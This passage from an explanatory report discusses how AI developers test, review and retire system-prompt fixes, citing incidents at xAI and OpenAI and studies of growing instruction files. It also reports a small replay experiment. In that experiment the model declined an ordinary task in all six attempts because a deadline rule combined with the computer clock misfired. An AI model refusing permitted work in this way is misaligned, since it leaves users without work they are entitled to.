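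xAI's promises have had the clearest test, with poor results. Publishing Grok's prompts and reviewing edits to them did not prevent the failure of 8 July. The promised review applied to employees who changed the prompt, so an update to other code may not have triggered it.

OpenAI's later record is mixed. It detected the faulty version of o4-mini within a week through monitoring, but took 25 days to restore the GPT-5.2 setting that it had accidentally shortened. OpenAI had written after the GPT-4o failure that there was no such thing as a "small" launch, but its staff may not have regarded a changed setting as a launch.

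Outsiders can use these incidents to judge how well the controls worked, but not whether staff followed them. A company could run every promised test and still miss a fault, or skip the tests for a year without a fault appearing. Outsiders could judge better if companies published a dated list of changes to prompts and filters, with the tests run on each. The list would also provide the total number of fixes, which is currently missing and is needed to calculate the rate of faulty ones.

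Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises mostly cover planned releases. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt overnight, which left no time for a trial with volunteers first. Neither company promised to set removal dates for emergency fixes, although Anthropic's continuing ablations could reveal prompt lines that no longer help.

### Removing old fixes

Instructions to AI systems tend to accumulate because adding one is easier than proving that another is no longer needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites Chakrabarti's study of 1,867 code repositories, in which instruction files for AI coding tools grew by an average of 226% over their lifetimes and older instructions were less likely to be deleted. Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 practitioners and found that 78% of developers changed such instructions to correct the AI's errors, most often by adding prohibitions, according to the developers' own reports.

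Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up cut them to 11,877, but about three weeks later they had reached 15,122. An automatic limit on the main file didn't stop the growth, because rules moved into other files.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures to find out whether old fixes were still needed. Each replay used two copies of the files from just before the fix, with the fix added to only one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times with each copy. The table shows how often each failure occurred.

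| Past failure | Type of fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documents | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that had since been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Running a command that erases unsaved work | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
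| Overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | No result | No result |

Only the check on outdated counts made a difference. In three of the other replays, the model avoided the old mistake without the fix. The last replay failed because Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in all six attempts. A different rule required it to avoid inessential work when a deadline was close, and the computer's clock made old deadlines look imminent. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the task and overestimated the time in two of three attempts with the fix and two of three without it.

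These results are suggestive at best. Three attempts without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. The replays of the em-dash and the dangerous command also provide little evidence about whether those fixes are still needed. Both copies included a written ban on em-dashes, and the model never tried the dangerous command, so the block was not tested. The reversed decision is the only case in which Sonnet 5.5 faced the old situation without its written rule and got it right. The original failures had also involved other models, and the reconstructed tasks may have lacked whatever caused them.

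The method is still attractive because it is cheap. All 30 attempts took ten minutes and about $3.55 of computing, so a maintainer could run 300 attempts on a single suspect rule for under $40. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording the model version for which each rule was written and repeating the test when the model changes. A rule that a new model doesn't need may still matter for an old one. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 wrote an em-dash in two of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote none in 12.

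Keeping an obsolete rule may do little harm. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 coding sessions in which the length of an instruction file, the order of its contents and conflicts within it had no statistically significant effect on how well agents followed instructions. The experiments on stacked instructions did show steep declines, but the results may differ because few of the rules in a real file apply to any one task. A maintainer doesn't need to delete rules just to shorten a prompt.

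The decision to remove a rule should depend on what happens if the rule turns out to be needed. Suppose the supermarket tests a new model without its line about cleaning products and gets 300 safe answers in a row. The true rate of dangerous answers could still be almost 1%. If customers ask 1,000 such questions a day, that could mean nearly ten dangerous answers daily, so the developer should keep the line. The same result would be good enough to drop OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins, since the worst outcome is that Codex mentions goblins a little more often.

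A developer removing a fix has to delete it from the program as well as from the current prompt. Otherwise a later update could bring it back, as happened with Grok's retired instructions.
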